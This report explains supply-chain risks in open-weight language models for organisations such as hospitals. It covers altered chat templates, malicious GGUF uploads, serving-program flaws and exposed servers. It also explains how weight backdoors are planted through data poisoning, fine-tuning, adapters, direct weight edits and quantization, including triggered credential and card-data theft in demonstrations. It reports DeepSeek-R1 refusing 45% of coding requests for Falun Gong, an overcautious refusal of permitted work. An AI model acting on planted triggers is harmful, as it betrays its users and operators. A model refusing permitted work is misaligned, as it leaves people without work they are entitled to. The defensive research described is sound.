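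One altered template instructed the model to give plausible but wrong answers to factual questions. Each model answered 500 questions under each condition. Another template instructed the model to include a web address chosen by the attacker. The researchers also ran three of the models as agents on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, to test whether the hidden instruction could make them take an extra step for the attacker.

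| What the researchers measured | Altered template, no trigger | Altered template, trigger present |
|---|---|---|
| Correct factual answers, average of 18 models | About 90% | 15% |
| Answers containing the attacker's web address | 0% | 90% |
| Answers with the address hidden from the reader | 0% | 81% |
| Agent tasks with the attacker's step carried out, Mistral 8B | Under 1% | 61% |
| The same, GPT-OSS 20B | Under 1% | 69% |
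| The same, Qwen3 8B | Under 1% | 19% |

Results varied widely around the averages. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 97% to 0.2%, while the smaller Qwen3 4B still got 68% right. Larger models generally did worse. The researchers suspect this is because they are better at following instructions, including hidden ones, but the data show only a correlation. Qwen3 8B's low score as an agent doesn't show that it is safe, since it often ran out of room while reasoning or focused only on the user's task.

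The wrong answers were also hard to spot. When asked what year Nikola Tesla moved to the United States, one model gave 1881 instead of 1884 in an otherwise normal sentence. A discharge letter that gave the wrong year for an operation would look just as ordinary.

Fogel and colleagues repeated the factual and web-address tests with three models on four serving programs (llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang). Success rates differed by less than 5% on average. This is expected because each program runs the template before the model processes the prompt, so changing the serving program would not protect users.

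Defenses against prompt injection also did little. They typically mark or filter text that an agent reads in emails and web pages, but the template's instruction doesn't come from those sources. On a second set of agent tasks, one defense reduced the attack's success rate with Mistral 8B from 83% to 36%, but the agent then completed none of its legitimate tasks. In a separate demonstration, a shopping agent sent a customer's card details (invented for the test) to the researchers' server in all four triggered runs, then completed the purchase as usual.

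#### Why checks on the weights find nothing

The altered model has the same weights as the clean one, so neither comparing the weights nor scanning them for signs of a backdoor will reveal the attack. Ordinary testing doesn't help much either, because without the trigger the altered template produces the same text as the original and the model gives the same answers.

Altering the template changes the fingerprint of the complete GGUF file, which contains the template. But to detect the change, the organization needs a trustworthy fingerprint of that particular file, and the original developer often publishes only the full-size model. A publisher's signature exposes an altered template only if it covers every file in the download.

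Hugging Face's scans also missed the attack. Fogel and colleagues uploaded several altered models to the site, and one went through all the scans without a warning. The researchers then removed the models. The scanners look for viruses, unsafe pickle instructions and known software flaws, and an extra condition in a template doesn't fall into any of these categories.

The researchers reported the problem in June 2025. Hugging Face decided it wasn't a vulnerability in its system, and the makers of LM Studio replied that users are responsible for reviewing what they download. Neither had promised a fix by the time the study appeared.

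#### Comparing the template with the original

A template is easy to review because it is readable text, at most a few hundred lines, and most developers publish the original with the full-size model. Staff can extract the template from the downloaded file, compare it with the original line by line, and ask about every difference. Fogel and colleagues released a tool for this.

They doubt that the comparison would work across a whole hub, because many organizations change templates for good reasons, such as adding their own safety instructions, and each change would raise an alarm. This is a much smaller problem for a hospital, which runs a handful of models and knows which changes it made itself.

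Reviewing templates may be manageable even for a hub. In April 2026 Hugging Face held about 1.8 million GGUF files, but these contained only 3,130 different templates. A small team could read them all in a few weeks and then review only new ones.

### Poisoned templates in real downloads

By November 2026 attackers were using the method. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3.27 million public repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious GGUF models from two sources. Hugging Face had recorded 2,428 downloads of them. Despite the title, the number of people who downloaded or ran the files is unknown.

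Three of the models targeted agents. When a user's message contained the trigger, the template added an instruction to download and run a program. This would work if the agent had permission to run commands. The other two carried a Windows remote-control program in the unused space after the weights. Some days after publishing the models, the attacker changed their templates so that the model began each answer by asking the user to run a command that would extract and start the hidden program.

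Because of the delay, someone who examined the template on the first day would have found nothing wrong, and a system that automatically fetched the latest version would later have replaced the clean template with the malicious one. An organization should approve one exact version of a model and keep its own copy, so that later changes on the hub don't affect it.

KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. One of the files was still available from Ollama's library, where its page showed 173 downloads. Disabling a repository does not remove copies that people already have. The names of at least four of the five models advertised the removal of safety restrictions, which would appeal to security staff whose requests a normal model refuses. Hugging Face's own team ran into such refusals during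 the break-in at the company.

### Code that comes with the model

When a model comes with its own Python code, its settings file points the software library to that code. The library normally won't run the code unless the user turns on an option, called "trust_remote_code" in Hugging Face's libraries. Instructions on a model's page sometimes ask users to turn it on, and many probably do so without reading the code. Storing the weights in a safe format doesn't protect users from this code once it runs.

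ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a case that JFrog investigated in November 2026. A new account published what appeared to be a small Llama model. The model's files contained a credential-stealing program that ran as soon as a user loaded the model with the option turned on. An AI agent had built the model and tested it on its own machine, so the program stole the agent's credentials first.

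A few hours later, the same account published another version without weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning. The site disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. The case suggests that attackers can now automate much of the work of making fake models.

Leaving off the option to run a repository's code is the right default, but flaws in the library can undermine it. The Hacker News' *Hugging Face Diffusers Flaws Could Let Model Repositories Execute Arbitrary Code* (2026) reports three flaws in Diffusers, a Hugging Face library for models that generate images, video and sound. The library checked for permission during a first request to the hub and downloaded the model in a second, so unchecked code could run without the user's permission. Version 0.38.0, released in May 2026, fixed all three flaws. Diffusers doesn't run chat models,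 but a hospital that generates images for research or training may well have it installed.

Some models can't run without their own code. The organization has to choose another model, wait until the standard library supports the design, or have a programmer read the code and store an approved copy. Such code is often only a few hundred lines long, so a reviewer can realistically read it, but can still miss a well-hidden flaw.

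### Flaws in serving programs

Serving programs are ordinary software and have ordinary bugs. llama.cpp runs GGUF models on modest machines, Ollama makes such models easy to install, and vLLM is built to serve many users at once on graphics processors. These three documented flaws each affected a widely used program:

- **llama-cpp-python**, which lets Python programs use llama.cpp, ran chat templates without restricting what they could do. A malicious template could therefore run any code on the machine, rather than merely add text to a conversation. Version 0.2.72 fixed the flaw (CVE-2024-34359) in May 2024.
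- **Ollama** failed to check one of the entries in the list of files that accompanies a model. The security company Wiz found that a malicious model source could use this to overwrite files on the server and, in some installations, take it over. Version 0.1.34 fixed the flaw (CVE-2024-37032), also in May 2024.
- **vLLM** had an optional component for splitting work between several machines. It accepted pickle data from the network without checking who had sent it, so anyone who could reach the right port could run code on the server. Version 0.8.5 fixed the flaw (CVE-2025-32444) in April 2025. Installations without the component were not affected.

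The flaws in llama-cpp-python and Ollama let attackers compromise the server through a malicious model, so choosing models from trusted sources would have reduced the risk. The vLLM flaw did not depend on the model, so an intruder elsewhere on the network could have taken control of a server even if its model files were safe.

Fogel and colleagues point out that a fully updated system, with the llama-cpp-python fix installed, is still vulnerable to template backdoors, because these use only features that every serving program has to support.

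Prompt updates fix known flaws, but an organization has to know what software it runs before it can update it. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend keeping a software bill of materials (a list of every component in a system) and regularly checking those components for known flaws. A hospital with such a list can find out in minutes whether a new warning affects its systems. Without one, someone has to search each server and may miss a copy of vLLM inside a transcription product that a vendor installed.

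### Local models open to the internet

The attacks above require a flaw or a malicious file, but attackers need neither when a model server is open to anyone, as many organizations and private users have left theirs. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. Changing one setting lets other machines connect, which a hospital needs if its doctors are to use a shared server. Without a firewall, the same setting lets anyone on the internet connect, and Ollama has no password protection of its own.

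*Silent Brothers* is a survey of Ollama servers by SentinelLABS, the research group of the security company SentinelOne, and Censys, a company that maps machines reachable over the internet. It found 175,108 servers in 130 countries over 293 days. The Hacker News (2026) reported in January that a little over 30% of them were in China. More than half were on the networks of telecom companies, which include home connections, and about a third were with the largest cloud companies.

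The total overstates how many servers were exposed on any given day. The researchers saw 36% of the servers only once, and a group of about 23,000 accounted for most of the activity. Home internet addresses also change, so the total may include some machines more than once. Still, 23,000 servers that stay open for months give attackers many targets.

The simplest thing an outsider can do is use the model for free. SentinelLABS expects criminals to produce spam and phishing messages this way while the owner pays for the electricity. A hospital would mainly notice that its model had become slow. If the model can search internal documents, an outsider could also ask it for a summary of a project or the passwords mentioned in a file. This would expose information the hospital bought its server to keep private, and the outsider would not need to break in.

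Ollama accepts commands to delete and install models through the same connection it uses for questions. An outsider with access to that connection could replace the hospital's vetted model with an altered one under the same name, and doctors would go on using it.

SentinelLABS considers servers with tools the most serious risk, and 48% of the servers it found advertised the ability to use them. Ollama lists this ability if a model can write requests to tools, even if the owner hasn't connected any. The share of servers through which an outsider could change files or run commands is probably much smaller, but the survey didn't measure it.

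### Which of these risks an organization can close

| Risk | Measure | Can it be closed fully? |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle file runs code when opened | Accept only safetensors or GGUF, and convert other models on a disposable machine | Yes |
| Program hidden after the weights in a GGUF file | Rebuild the file so that it contains only the listed parts | Yes |
| Altered chat template | Replace it with the developer's original and approve every later change | Yes, if the developer is honest |
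| Code supplied with the model | Refuse it, or review it and keep a fixed copy | Yes by refusing it, only partly by reviewing it |
| Flaws in libraries and serving programs | Update promptly and give the program few permissions | No, because undiscovered flaws remain |
| Server open to outsiders | Block outside access, require a login and test regularly from outside | Yes, as long as someone keeps checking |

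Many hospitals could deal with the first three risks at once by doing their own quantization. They would download the developer's full-size safetensors files, with the original template, and produce the smaller GGUF file themselves. llama.cpp includes a tool for this that runs without a graphics processor, although a large model's full-size files take a long time to download and a lot of disk space. The hospital then doesn't have to trust a repackager. It still has to trust the developer, whose template could contain a backdoor, but the template is short enough for someone to read.

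Düzgün's free tool, gguf-radar, helps when only a third party's GGUF file is available. It looks for suspicious templates and hidden material without running the model, and can write a clean copy with the same weights. According to Düzgün, ordinary antivirus programs missed the compressed version of the hidden Windows program. The tool is new and most of the evidence for how well it works so far comes from Düzgün, so it would be sensible to read the template as well.

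Flaws in the serving program need a different approach, because inspecting the download won't find them all. The program should run under an account that can read the model files and little else, on a machine that can connect to the internet or the hospital's other systems only when there is a specific reason. An intruder who exploited an unknown flaw would then control a server that handles doctors' questions, which is serious, but would not automatically have access to the patient database.

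## How poisoning and tampering put a backdoor into the weights

Reading a model's files can reveal an altered chat template but not a backdoor in the weights. An attacker can plant such a backdoor with the same training methods that honest developers use, and several groups have measured how little data, money and access this takes.

### How a trigger becomes tied to a behavior

Fine-tuning shifts the weights slightly after each example to bring the model's answer closer to the one in the example. An attacker can exploit this with pairs of examples, such as two copies of a doctor's note that differ only in the name of the clinic. The training data pairs one note with a sound discharge letter and the other with a letter that recommends a particular manufacturer's drug. The model already writes sound letters, so the first example barely moves the weights, but if another change spoiled the sound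 letter, further training on that example would correct it. The second example moves the weights a lot. Since only the clinic's name differs, the weights can fit both examples only if the drug recommendation depends on the name.

After enough pairs, the model recommends the drug for that clinic and writes the same letters as before for every other one.

The anchoring examples also determine how narrow the trigger is. If an attacker includes notes from clinics with similar names, all paired with sound letters, the backdoor reacts to only one name. Without such examples, the model may also react to similar names, which may be why researchers disagree about how exact a trigger has to be. In one set of experiments described below, similar-looking triggers usually had no effect. But Microsoft's researchers found that partial or approximate versions can also activate a backdoor, according to The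 Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026).

In Anthropic's Sleeper Agents study, the trigger was the year mentioned in the prompt. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026) describes MetaBackdoor, an attack by researchers from Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo in which the trigger is the length of the input. Planting it took as few as 90 poisoned examples. In one demonstration, the model tried to email the conversation to an outsider in 75% of trials once the text passed 700 tokens. That is about a page of English, so an ordinary patient history would set it off, and a filter that looks for suspicious words would find none.

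### How the trigger works inside the model

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from Gaperon, a family of English and French models that its makers deliberately trained with harmless backdoors. After certain trigger words, an English text continues in French or German, up to 99% of the time. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, summarize two earlier studies of how this happens. In the version with 8 billion weights, the French trigger works in three stages:

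1. Early layers combine the separate trigger words into one signal at the position of the last word.
2. The signal passes through the middle layers in a form that the usual tests for a text's language don't pick up.
3. The final layer converts the signal into a strong preference for French words.

The model could already write French, and the backdoor connected the trigger to that ability. This helps explain why a few examples can be enough, since training only has to create the link. Antoun and colleagues suggest that more dangerous backdoors may work similarly, by switching on abilities that safety training normally suppresses.

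They then used a sparse autoencoder to look for the parts of the signal that matter. This tool breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, each tending to become active for one kind of content. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from translation requests and ordinary text almost perfectly, but turning off most of these features did not stop the switch to French.

Features in the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to and passes on, gave more control. In the best runs on the 8-billion-weight model, turning off a group of them cut the share of French answers by 79 percentage points, and turning on a single one made 95% of clean prompts continue in French. German was much harder to control. The researchers could find the features only because they knew the triggers, which a hospital would not. The method also did not work reliably on the 24-billion-weight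 version.

Microsoft found, in poisoned models of its own, that a trigger changes attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier word matters in predicting the next one. The Hacker News reports that when a trigger is present, attention treats the trigger words almost in isolation from the rest of the prompt. The output also becomes much less random, since the model moves toward one planted response instead of many reasonable ones.

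### Planting documents in the training data

An attacker without access to a model can publish text that its developer will collect for training. Until recently, researchers mostly assumed that such an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so they seemed harder to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. The standard amount of text was about 20 tokens per weight, a ratio earlier research had found efficient. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing some normal text, then the trigger, then gibberish. The models were meant to learn to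 produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

The researchers measured the attack's success by perplexity, which is low for predictable text and high for random text. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant visibly degraded output. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 were too few. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made almost no difference to the attack's success.

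The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them total 420,000 tokens. The table compares this with the total training text and with the number of documents an attacker would need to reach 0.1% of it.

| Weights in the model | Tokens of training text | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | About 7,100 |
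| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | About 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | About 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | About 155,000 |

The old assumption overstated the attacker's work by a factor of about 600 for the largest model. One person could write or generate 250 documents in a day.

#### What the gibberish test does and does not show

Gibberish is a convenient test because it is harmless and researchers can measure it right after pre-training. But it is a poor imitation of a real attack, since a doctor would notice a page of nonsense immediately. It is also a simple behavior to teach. A backdoor that altered doses in one clinic's discharge letters would require the model to recognize the situation and give a plausible wrong answer, which might take many more poisoned examples.

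The researchers found the same pattern with two behaviors other than producing gibberish. They tested switching from English to German by continuing the training of a model with 6.9 billion weights, and they planted obedience to harmful requests while fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

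Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pre-training survives the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant. They found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the language switch, so some backdoors may fade. They also added the poisoned documents directly to a prepared training set, but a real attacker's documents would first have to get past the developer's filters. Their largest model is also small compared with leading open-weight models, which have hundreds of billions of weights.

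In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Zhang (2026) tested whether a backdoor planted during pretraining survives clean fine-tuning. He pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on partly poisoned text, then used only clean data to turn each into an agent that runs commands on a computer. With 0.1% poison, the largest model carried out the attacker's command in about 92% of triggered cases and behaved normally otherwise. Success rose with model size and remained above zero at a poison rate of 0.0005%, although a backdoor that fires only occasionally is much less useful to an attacker. His models were even smaller than those of Souly and colleagues, but the backdoor produced a realistic attack and survived the fine-tuning.

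A trial on a published model had a different result. The training text of Apertus, a Swiss family of open models, contained 50 planted conversations, each repeated twice, meant to make the models answer in German after a trigger. In early tests by Antoun and colleagues, the released models did not reliably respond to the trigger, probably because there were so few examples. This is consistent with the finding that 100 documents were not enough.

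Getting text into the training data seems feasible. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used public training set. That is far more than the attacks in either study needed.

### Medical misinformation without a trigger

A medical model can be dangerous without a backdoor. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, Alber and colleagues examined what happens when training data contains false medical claims. They replaced small parts of the Pile, a large public text collection, with articles that a language model had written to contain medical errors.

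The smallest amount of poisoned data was 0.001% of the training tokens. For a model with 4 billion weights, this was one million of 100 billion tokens, or about 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation, which cost around $5 to generate. Clinicians who didn't know which model had produced each answer judged whether it could harm patients. The poisoned model produced 4.8% more harmful content than the clean one.

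This increase is modest, but users can be exposed to it without entering a trigger word. The poisoned models also did as well as the clean ones on standard tests of medical knowledge, so a hospital comparing models by their published scores would have had no reason to prefer the clean one.

Alber and colleagues propose screening a model's answers instead of its training data. Their program picks out the medical terms in an answer and the relation the answer claims between them, such as "drug A treats disease B". It then looks for that relation in a knowledge graph, a database of accepted medical relations, and flags the answer if the relation is missing. The screen caught 91.9% of the harmful passages, with an F1 score of 85.7%. These figures imply that about one in five flagged passages was harmless.

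For a hospital, the screen's main advantage is that it needs neither the training data nor the developer's cooperation. It checks output, so it can be used on a model of any origin. It would probably flag a new treatment that isn't in the database yet, and it would miss errors that don't concern a general medical relation, such as the wrong date for a patient's operation.

### Fine-tuning a backdoor into a published model

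An attacker can also download a finished model, train a backdoor into it and upload the result. Three demonstrations in 2026 showed that this is cheap.

Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, first tested whether fine-tuning could make a model use a different JavaScript coding style even when the user told it not to. When this worked, she tried to make the model write code with security flaws. According to Digital Trends, ten poisoned examples were enough for the model to "reliably" produce code that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. This took about an hour and cost less than $100. The article gives no success rate, so the backdoor's reliability is unclear.

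She also found that larger models were easier to poison than smaller ones. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier study that found the same, so a hospital shouldn't expect a bigger model to be more resistant.

The security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented graphics processor to put a backdoor into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba. When the researchers ran the model through OpenAI's Codex command-line program, the trigger made the model hand over a project's credentials, Help Net Security reports. The blogger slabb puts the cost at under $50 in *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*. Neither source gives a success rate, so this is evidence that the attack can work in a real coding tool, but not of how often it would.

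The best-documented demonstration is *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, from AISLE, a company that sells software that finds and fixes security flaws in code. Mada put the same backdoor into five open-weight models with 8 billion to 117 billion weights: two from Alibaba and one each from OpenAI, Cohere and IBM. Each model was to repair security flaws correctly, but add a harmless marker line when the code came from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. There was no trigger word, so the models had to recognize the kernel from its file names and coding style.

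Most of the training runs used 2,500 examples, of which 802 contained the marker. The others included similar flaws from other operating systems, which kept the trigger narrow. Training took between 14 minutes and a few hours on one graphics processor, and cost about $30. Mada then gave each model 941 test prompts:

- On 613 prompts with Linux kernel code, every model added the marker every time.
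- On 328 prompts with other code, no model ever added it.
- The models still repaired the original flaw correctly in every case.

These results are almost suspiciously clean, and they come from a company with a product to sell. Zero activations in 328 prompts is compatible with a true activation rate of up to about 0.9%. The tests also had the same form as the training examples, and the 463 prompts based on files not seen in training came from only four files. The backdoor might therefore fire less consistently in everyday use, where requests vary more. But even a much less reliable backdoor would be useful to an attacker, and a reviewer who only checked whether the flaw was gone would approve the code.

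flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, a reply to an essay from Paxton-Fear's company, argues that none of this makes open weights uniquely dangerous. A hostile fine-tune is a new file with a new fingerprint, so anyone who insists on the developer's original file will never load it. An organization that has the weights can also examine them, which a customer of a hosted model can't do. Both points are right, but they help least in the common case where a hospital wants a version that somebody has fine-tuned on medical text, because that file is supposed to differ from the original.

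A hospital could also accidentally poison its own model by fine-tuning it on a dataset from a hub. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets, like poisoned models, can lead to an attacker's code running on the user's machine. Ninety examples were enough for MetaBackdoor, and that many would be easy to overlook in a dataset of tens of thousands.

### Adapters

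Mada made all five backdoors with LoRA, the most common type of adapter. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. Models store their weights in large grids of numbers, and a 4,096 by 4,096 grid contains about 16.8 million. LoRA represents the correction to such a grid as the product of two narrow grids, for example 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, which together contain about 131,000 numbers, or 0.8% as many. Training therefore takes little compute, and people can share adapters as small files.

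The small size says little about how much an adapter can change, since Mada's clean base models never produced the marker and the adapters made them produce it every time. The publisher can distribute the adapter by itself or merge it into the weights and upload a complete model. These look very different to a defender:

- With a separate adapter, the base model is still the developer's original and will pass a signature check, so an organization that checks only the base model will miss the backdoor. On the other hand, deleting the adapter removes the backdoor completely.
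- With a merged model, there is no separate file to delete. The organization has to go back to the developer's original and give up the improvements that the adapter offered.

Users are drawn to adapters that offer a specific benefit. The November program of OWASP (2026), a software security nonprofit, included a demonstration of a community adapter advertised as making a coding model write more secure code. The model did so until the presenter used the trigger word, then produced flaws such as a missing login check, which a reviewer could easily mistake for a programmer's accidental error. Hospitals would face the same problem with a backdoored adapter advertised as improving radiology reports.

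### Changing selected weights directly

Fine-tuning usually changes weights throughout the model. Attackers can also change only a small part of it, and newer model designs have new parts they can target this way.

Some recent models include a large lookup table of stored numbers. Short sequences of words in the input select rows from the table, and a set of connecting weights determines how strongly those rows influence the answer. The table gives the model more knowledge without much extra computation. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which Alibaba released in August 2026, has 176 billion weights, about 51 billion of them in such a table.

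*BadEngram* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), from the team that studied chat-template backdoors, targets this part of the model. The attack leaves the table and the main body of the model unchanged and retrains only the 32.8 million connecting weights, which are 0.019% of the total. At 16 bits per weight, they take up about 66 megabytes in a model of roughly 350 gigabytes. The training rewards the planted behavior when the trigger is present and penalizes it otherwise.

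The planted behavior was to obey harmful requests the model would normally refuse. The researchers tested it on 115 requests from HarmBench and 50 from AdvBench, two standard collections of such requests, and counted only answers that contained real harmful content.

| Model and input | Harmful answers, HarmBench | Harmful answers, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no trigger | 1.7% | 0.0% |
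| Original model, trigger present | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Altered model, no trigger | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Altered model, trigger present | 47.8% | 64.0% |

The success rates are well below those Mada reported, and the test sets are small, so the margin of error is several points. A second trigger reached 67% on HarmBench. On 100 ordinary factual questions, the altered model answered 84 correctly and the original 87, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

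To locate the backdoor, the researchers built a tiny model with 14.2 million weights and a similar table. The attack succeeded 96.6% of the time on this model. When they blocked the path from the table to the rest of the model while the model processed the trigger, the rate fell to 0.32%. The backdoor therefore depended on that path, at least in the tiny model.

An attacker would gain little from using this backdoor on a hospital, since someone has to type the trigger and then ask for something harmful. More importantly, checking the main weights would have missed the change, even if the check included the table. Fogel and colleagues showed that checking every weight catches it.

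Lazarus, an attack by Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos, needed even fewer changes and no training. It changes dormant neurons. A neuron is a small unit that combines its inputs using its weights, and a dormant one rarely activates, so changing it has almost no effect on normal answers. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that changing fewer than ten such neurons was enough to make a model recognize a trigger and produce an attacker's command.

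TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code* describes a test on NVIDIA's Nemotron-Terminal-8B and puts the number at ten. The model worked normally as an agent for three steps of a programming task. The trigger was an ordinary error message from a server, after which the model issued a command to download and run an outside program. This single demonstration doesn't show how reliably the backdoor works. Papailiopoulos also says that Anthropic's Claude worked out much of the technique after he asked it whether someone could plant a backdoor without retraining. If so, attackers may not need much expertise in how models work.

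### Backdoors that appear after quantization

Quantization can change a model's behavior as well as its size. A 16-bit number can take about 65,000 values and a 4-bit number only 16, so many different full-precision weights become the same weight after rounding. For example, 0.28 and 0.33 both become 0.3 if that is the nearest available value. Two models that differ throughout at full precision can therefore become identical after quantization.

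An attacker can exploit this by publishing a model that behaves well at full precision but badly once rounded. Researchers at ETH Zurich first showed this for language models in 2024. A year later they extended the attack to the quantization methods used in GGUF files, which round in a more complicated way. In their tests on three popular models, the quantized version wrote insecure code up to about 89 percentage points more often than the full-precision version, and inserted content chosen by the attacker up to 85 points more often.

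This kind of attack needs no trigger word, because the quantization itself activates the behavior. Doing its own quantization gives a hospital only limited protection, because its technicians would activate the attack themselves if the publisher of the full-precision model had prepared it. The hospital should test the quantized file that its doctors will use, because testing the full-size version on a rented server would miss the problem.

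Other ways of adapting a model can have a similar effect. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026) describes BadBone, an attack on image-recognition models. Its trigger does nothing until the user adapts the model to a new task with prompt learning, a method that takes little compute. In one test the trigger succeeded 0.1% of the time before adaptation, the same as in a clean model, and in standard tests it succeeded close to 99% of the time afterwards. These numbers may not hold for language models, but the practical advice is still to test a model again after every change.

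### Who could plant a backdoor, and whether anyone has

Few of these attacks require access to the developer.

| Where the attacker acts | What the attacker needs | Which users are affected |
|---|---|---|
| Web text for pre-training | Pages that the developer collects and doesn't filter out | Everyone who uses the model or a version derived from it |
| The developer's fine-tuning data | Work as a contractor, or a contribution to a dataset that the developer uses | The same |
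| The developer's training process or released files | A job there, or a break-in | The same |
| A fine-tuned, edited, merged or quantized copy | A hub account | Those who choose that copy |
| An adapter | A hub account | Those who add it to their model |
| The model on the organization's own server | Write access to the stored files | That organization |

Attacks that start with a hub account are the easiest, but the attacker has to persuade people to choose the altered copy. Poisoned training text could reach far more people, but the attacker can't tell whether the developer will use it or whether the backdoor will survive. For an attacker targeting one hospital, the hospital's own server might be the best target, since a stolen administrator's password would be enough.

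No criminal or government is publicly known to have used a backdoor in a language model's weights against real users. The triggers in Gaperon and Apertus were harmless, and the models' own developers put them there. PoisonGPT, which Mada cites as a case outside the laboratory, was also a demonstration, in which a security company altered a model to repeat a false claim and uploaded it under a look-alike name. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus. The malicious GGUF models that attackers published in 2026 relied on altered templates and hidden programs, which are easier to make and use than backdoors in the weights.

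The lack of known cases is only weak reassurance, because so few people could notice one. Harabor, Ye and colleagues note in *Ghost Hunt* that individuals uploaded most of the "abliterated" models on Hugging Face, and that some have millions of downloads. Removing a model's refusals already changes its weights, so a backdoor added at the same time would not stand out as a difference from the original.

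## What tests have found in Chinese open-weight models

Western officials worry that a Chinese laboratory could have planted something in one of its open-weight models, perhaps under pressure from its government. Between November 2025 and October 2026, four companies published relevant tests. Each sells something that customers are more likely to buy if they worry about the models they use. Three measured the security of code the models wrote, and one caught a model trying to upload a file. None of the companies has shown that a developer planted anything.

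### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike published a test of DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek had released that January. The researchers gave the model ordinary programming tasks and varied the description of the customer, for example by specifying no customer or a company in Tibet. They ran the published weights themselves, so the filters on DeepSeek's hosted service could not affect the answers. They also tested open-weight models from Western developers for comparison, and each model answered 30,250 prompts.

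CrowdStrike found serious security flaws in 19% of the programs DeepSeek-R1 wrote when the prompt contained no politically sensitive words, and in 27.2% when the prompt said the customer ran an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike called this an increase of almost 50%, which is correct in relative terms and amounts to about eight more flawed programs in every hundred. CrowdStrike also tried many such descriptions and highlighted the largest increase, and the largest of many noisy measurements usually overstates the true effect.

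DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, while the Western models almost always wrote it. In some cases it refused after writing a full plan for the program in its reasoning. No outside filter was involved, so the refusals came from the weights and also occur when the model runs locally.

Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* summarizes the CrowdStrike result in its technical appendix, saying that trigger words affect the average quality of a model's code but not every response. A buyer who runs each test prompt once, which Booz Allen says is normal in corporate purchasing, would learn very little. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27%, a tester needs about 400 programs for each description.

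### Code written for US government users

In May 2026, Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting company that earns most of its money from the US government, compared four Chinese models with one American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (*What's in America's Code?*, 2026). The design resembles CrowdStrike's. Each model received the same standing instruction to act as a helpful assistant that generates code, followed by one of 27 endings. One ending was "for a United States federal agency", others named Tibet or Falun Gong, and some were harmless controls such as a local restaurant.

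Four of the eight tasks were to write a new program, such as an internal administration console, and three were to add a feature to an existing program. The eighth was to find ten security flaws that the researchers had planted in about 700 lines of code.

The main result compares the federal agency ending with no ending at all:

| Model | Developer's country | Change in vulnerability score |
|---|---|---|
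| Qwen3-Coder | China | 130% higher |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.5 | China | 20% higher for one, 5% higher for the other |
| Kimi K2.5 | China | No change |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | United States | 18% lower |

Booz Allen says the code looked secure and passed ordinary review but failed security testing. It says it saw no model insert a backdoor and has no proof that the flaws are intentional.

#### How much the numbers can bear

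The appendix counts 3,389 test runs, while the main document says "more than 2,800". Booz Allen scored only 1,016 of the runs for vulnerabilities, citing refusals. That is about 200 scored runs per model, or seven or eight for each of the 27 endings if they were evenly spread. Booz Allen repeated its key tests up to 15 times, so the comparison in the table probably uses more than seven or eight runs per ending. Even with 15 runs, a few very bad programs could change a score substantially, and Booz Allen gives neither a margin of error nor its method for calculating the score. A change of 5% is almost certainly indistinguishable from zero. The 130% change is harder to dismiss, but the true figure could be much higher or lower.

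Discarding the refusals may also skew the comparison between customers. If a model refuses more often for some customers than for others, the remaining programs may not be equally difficult.

Booz Allen's 27 endings include a central government agency of the People's Republic of China, but neither document gives the change in score for that ending or for the local restaurant. Without those figures, readers can't tell whether Qwen3-Coder writes worse code for the US government in particular or for any customer that sounds like a large bureaucracy. The endings also include no government agency from a country other than the US and China.

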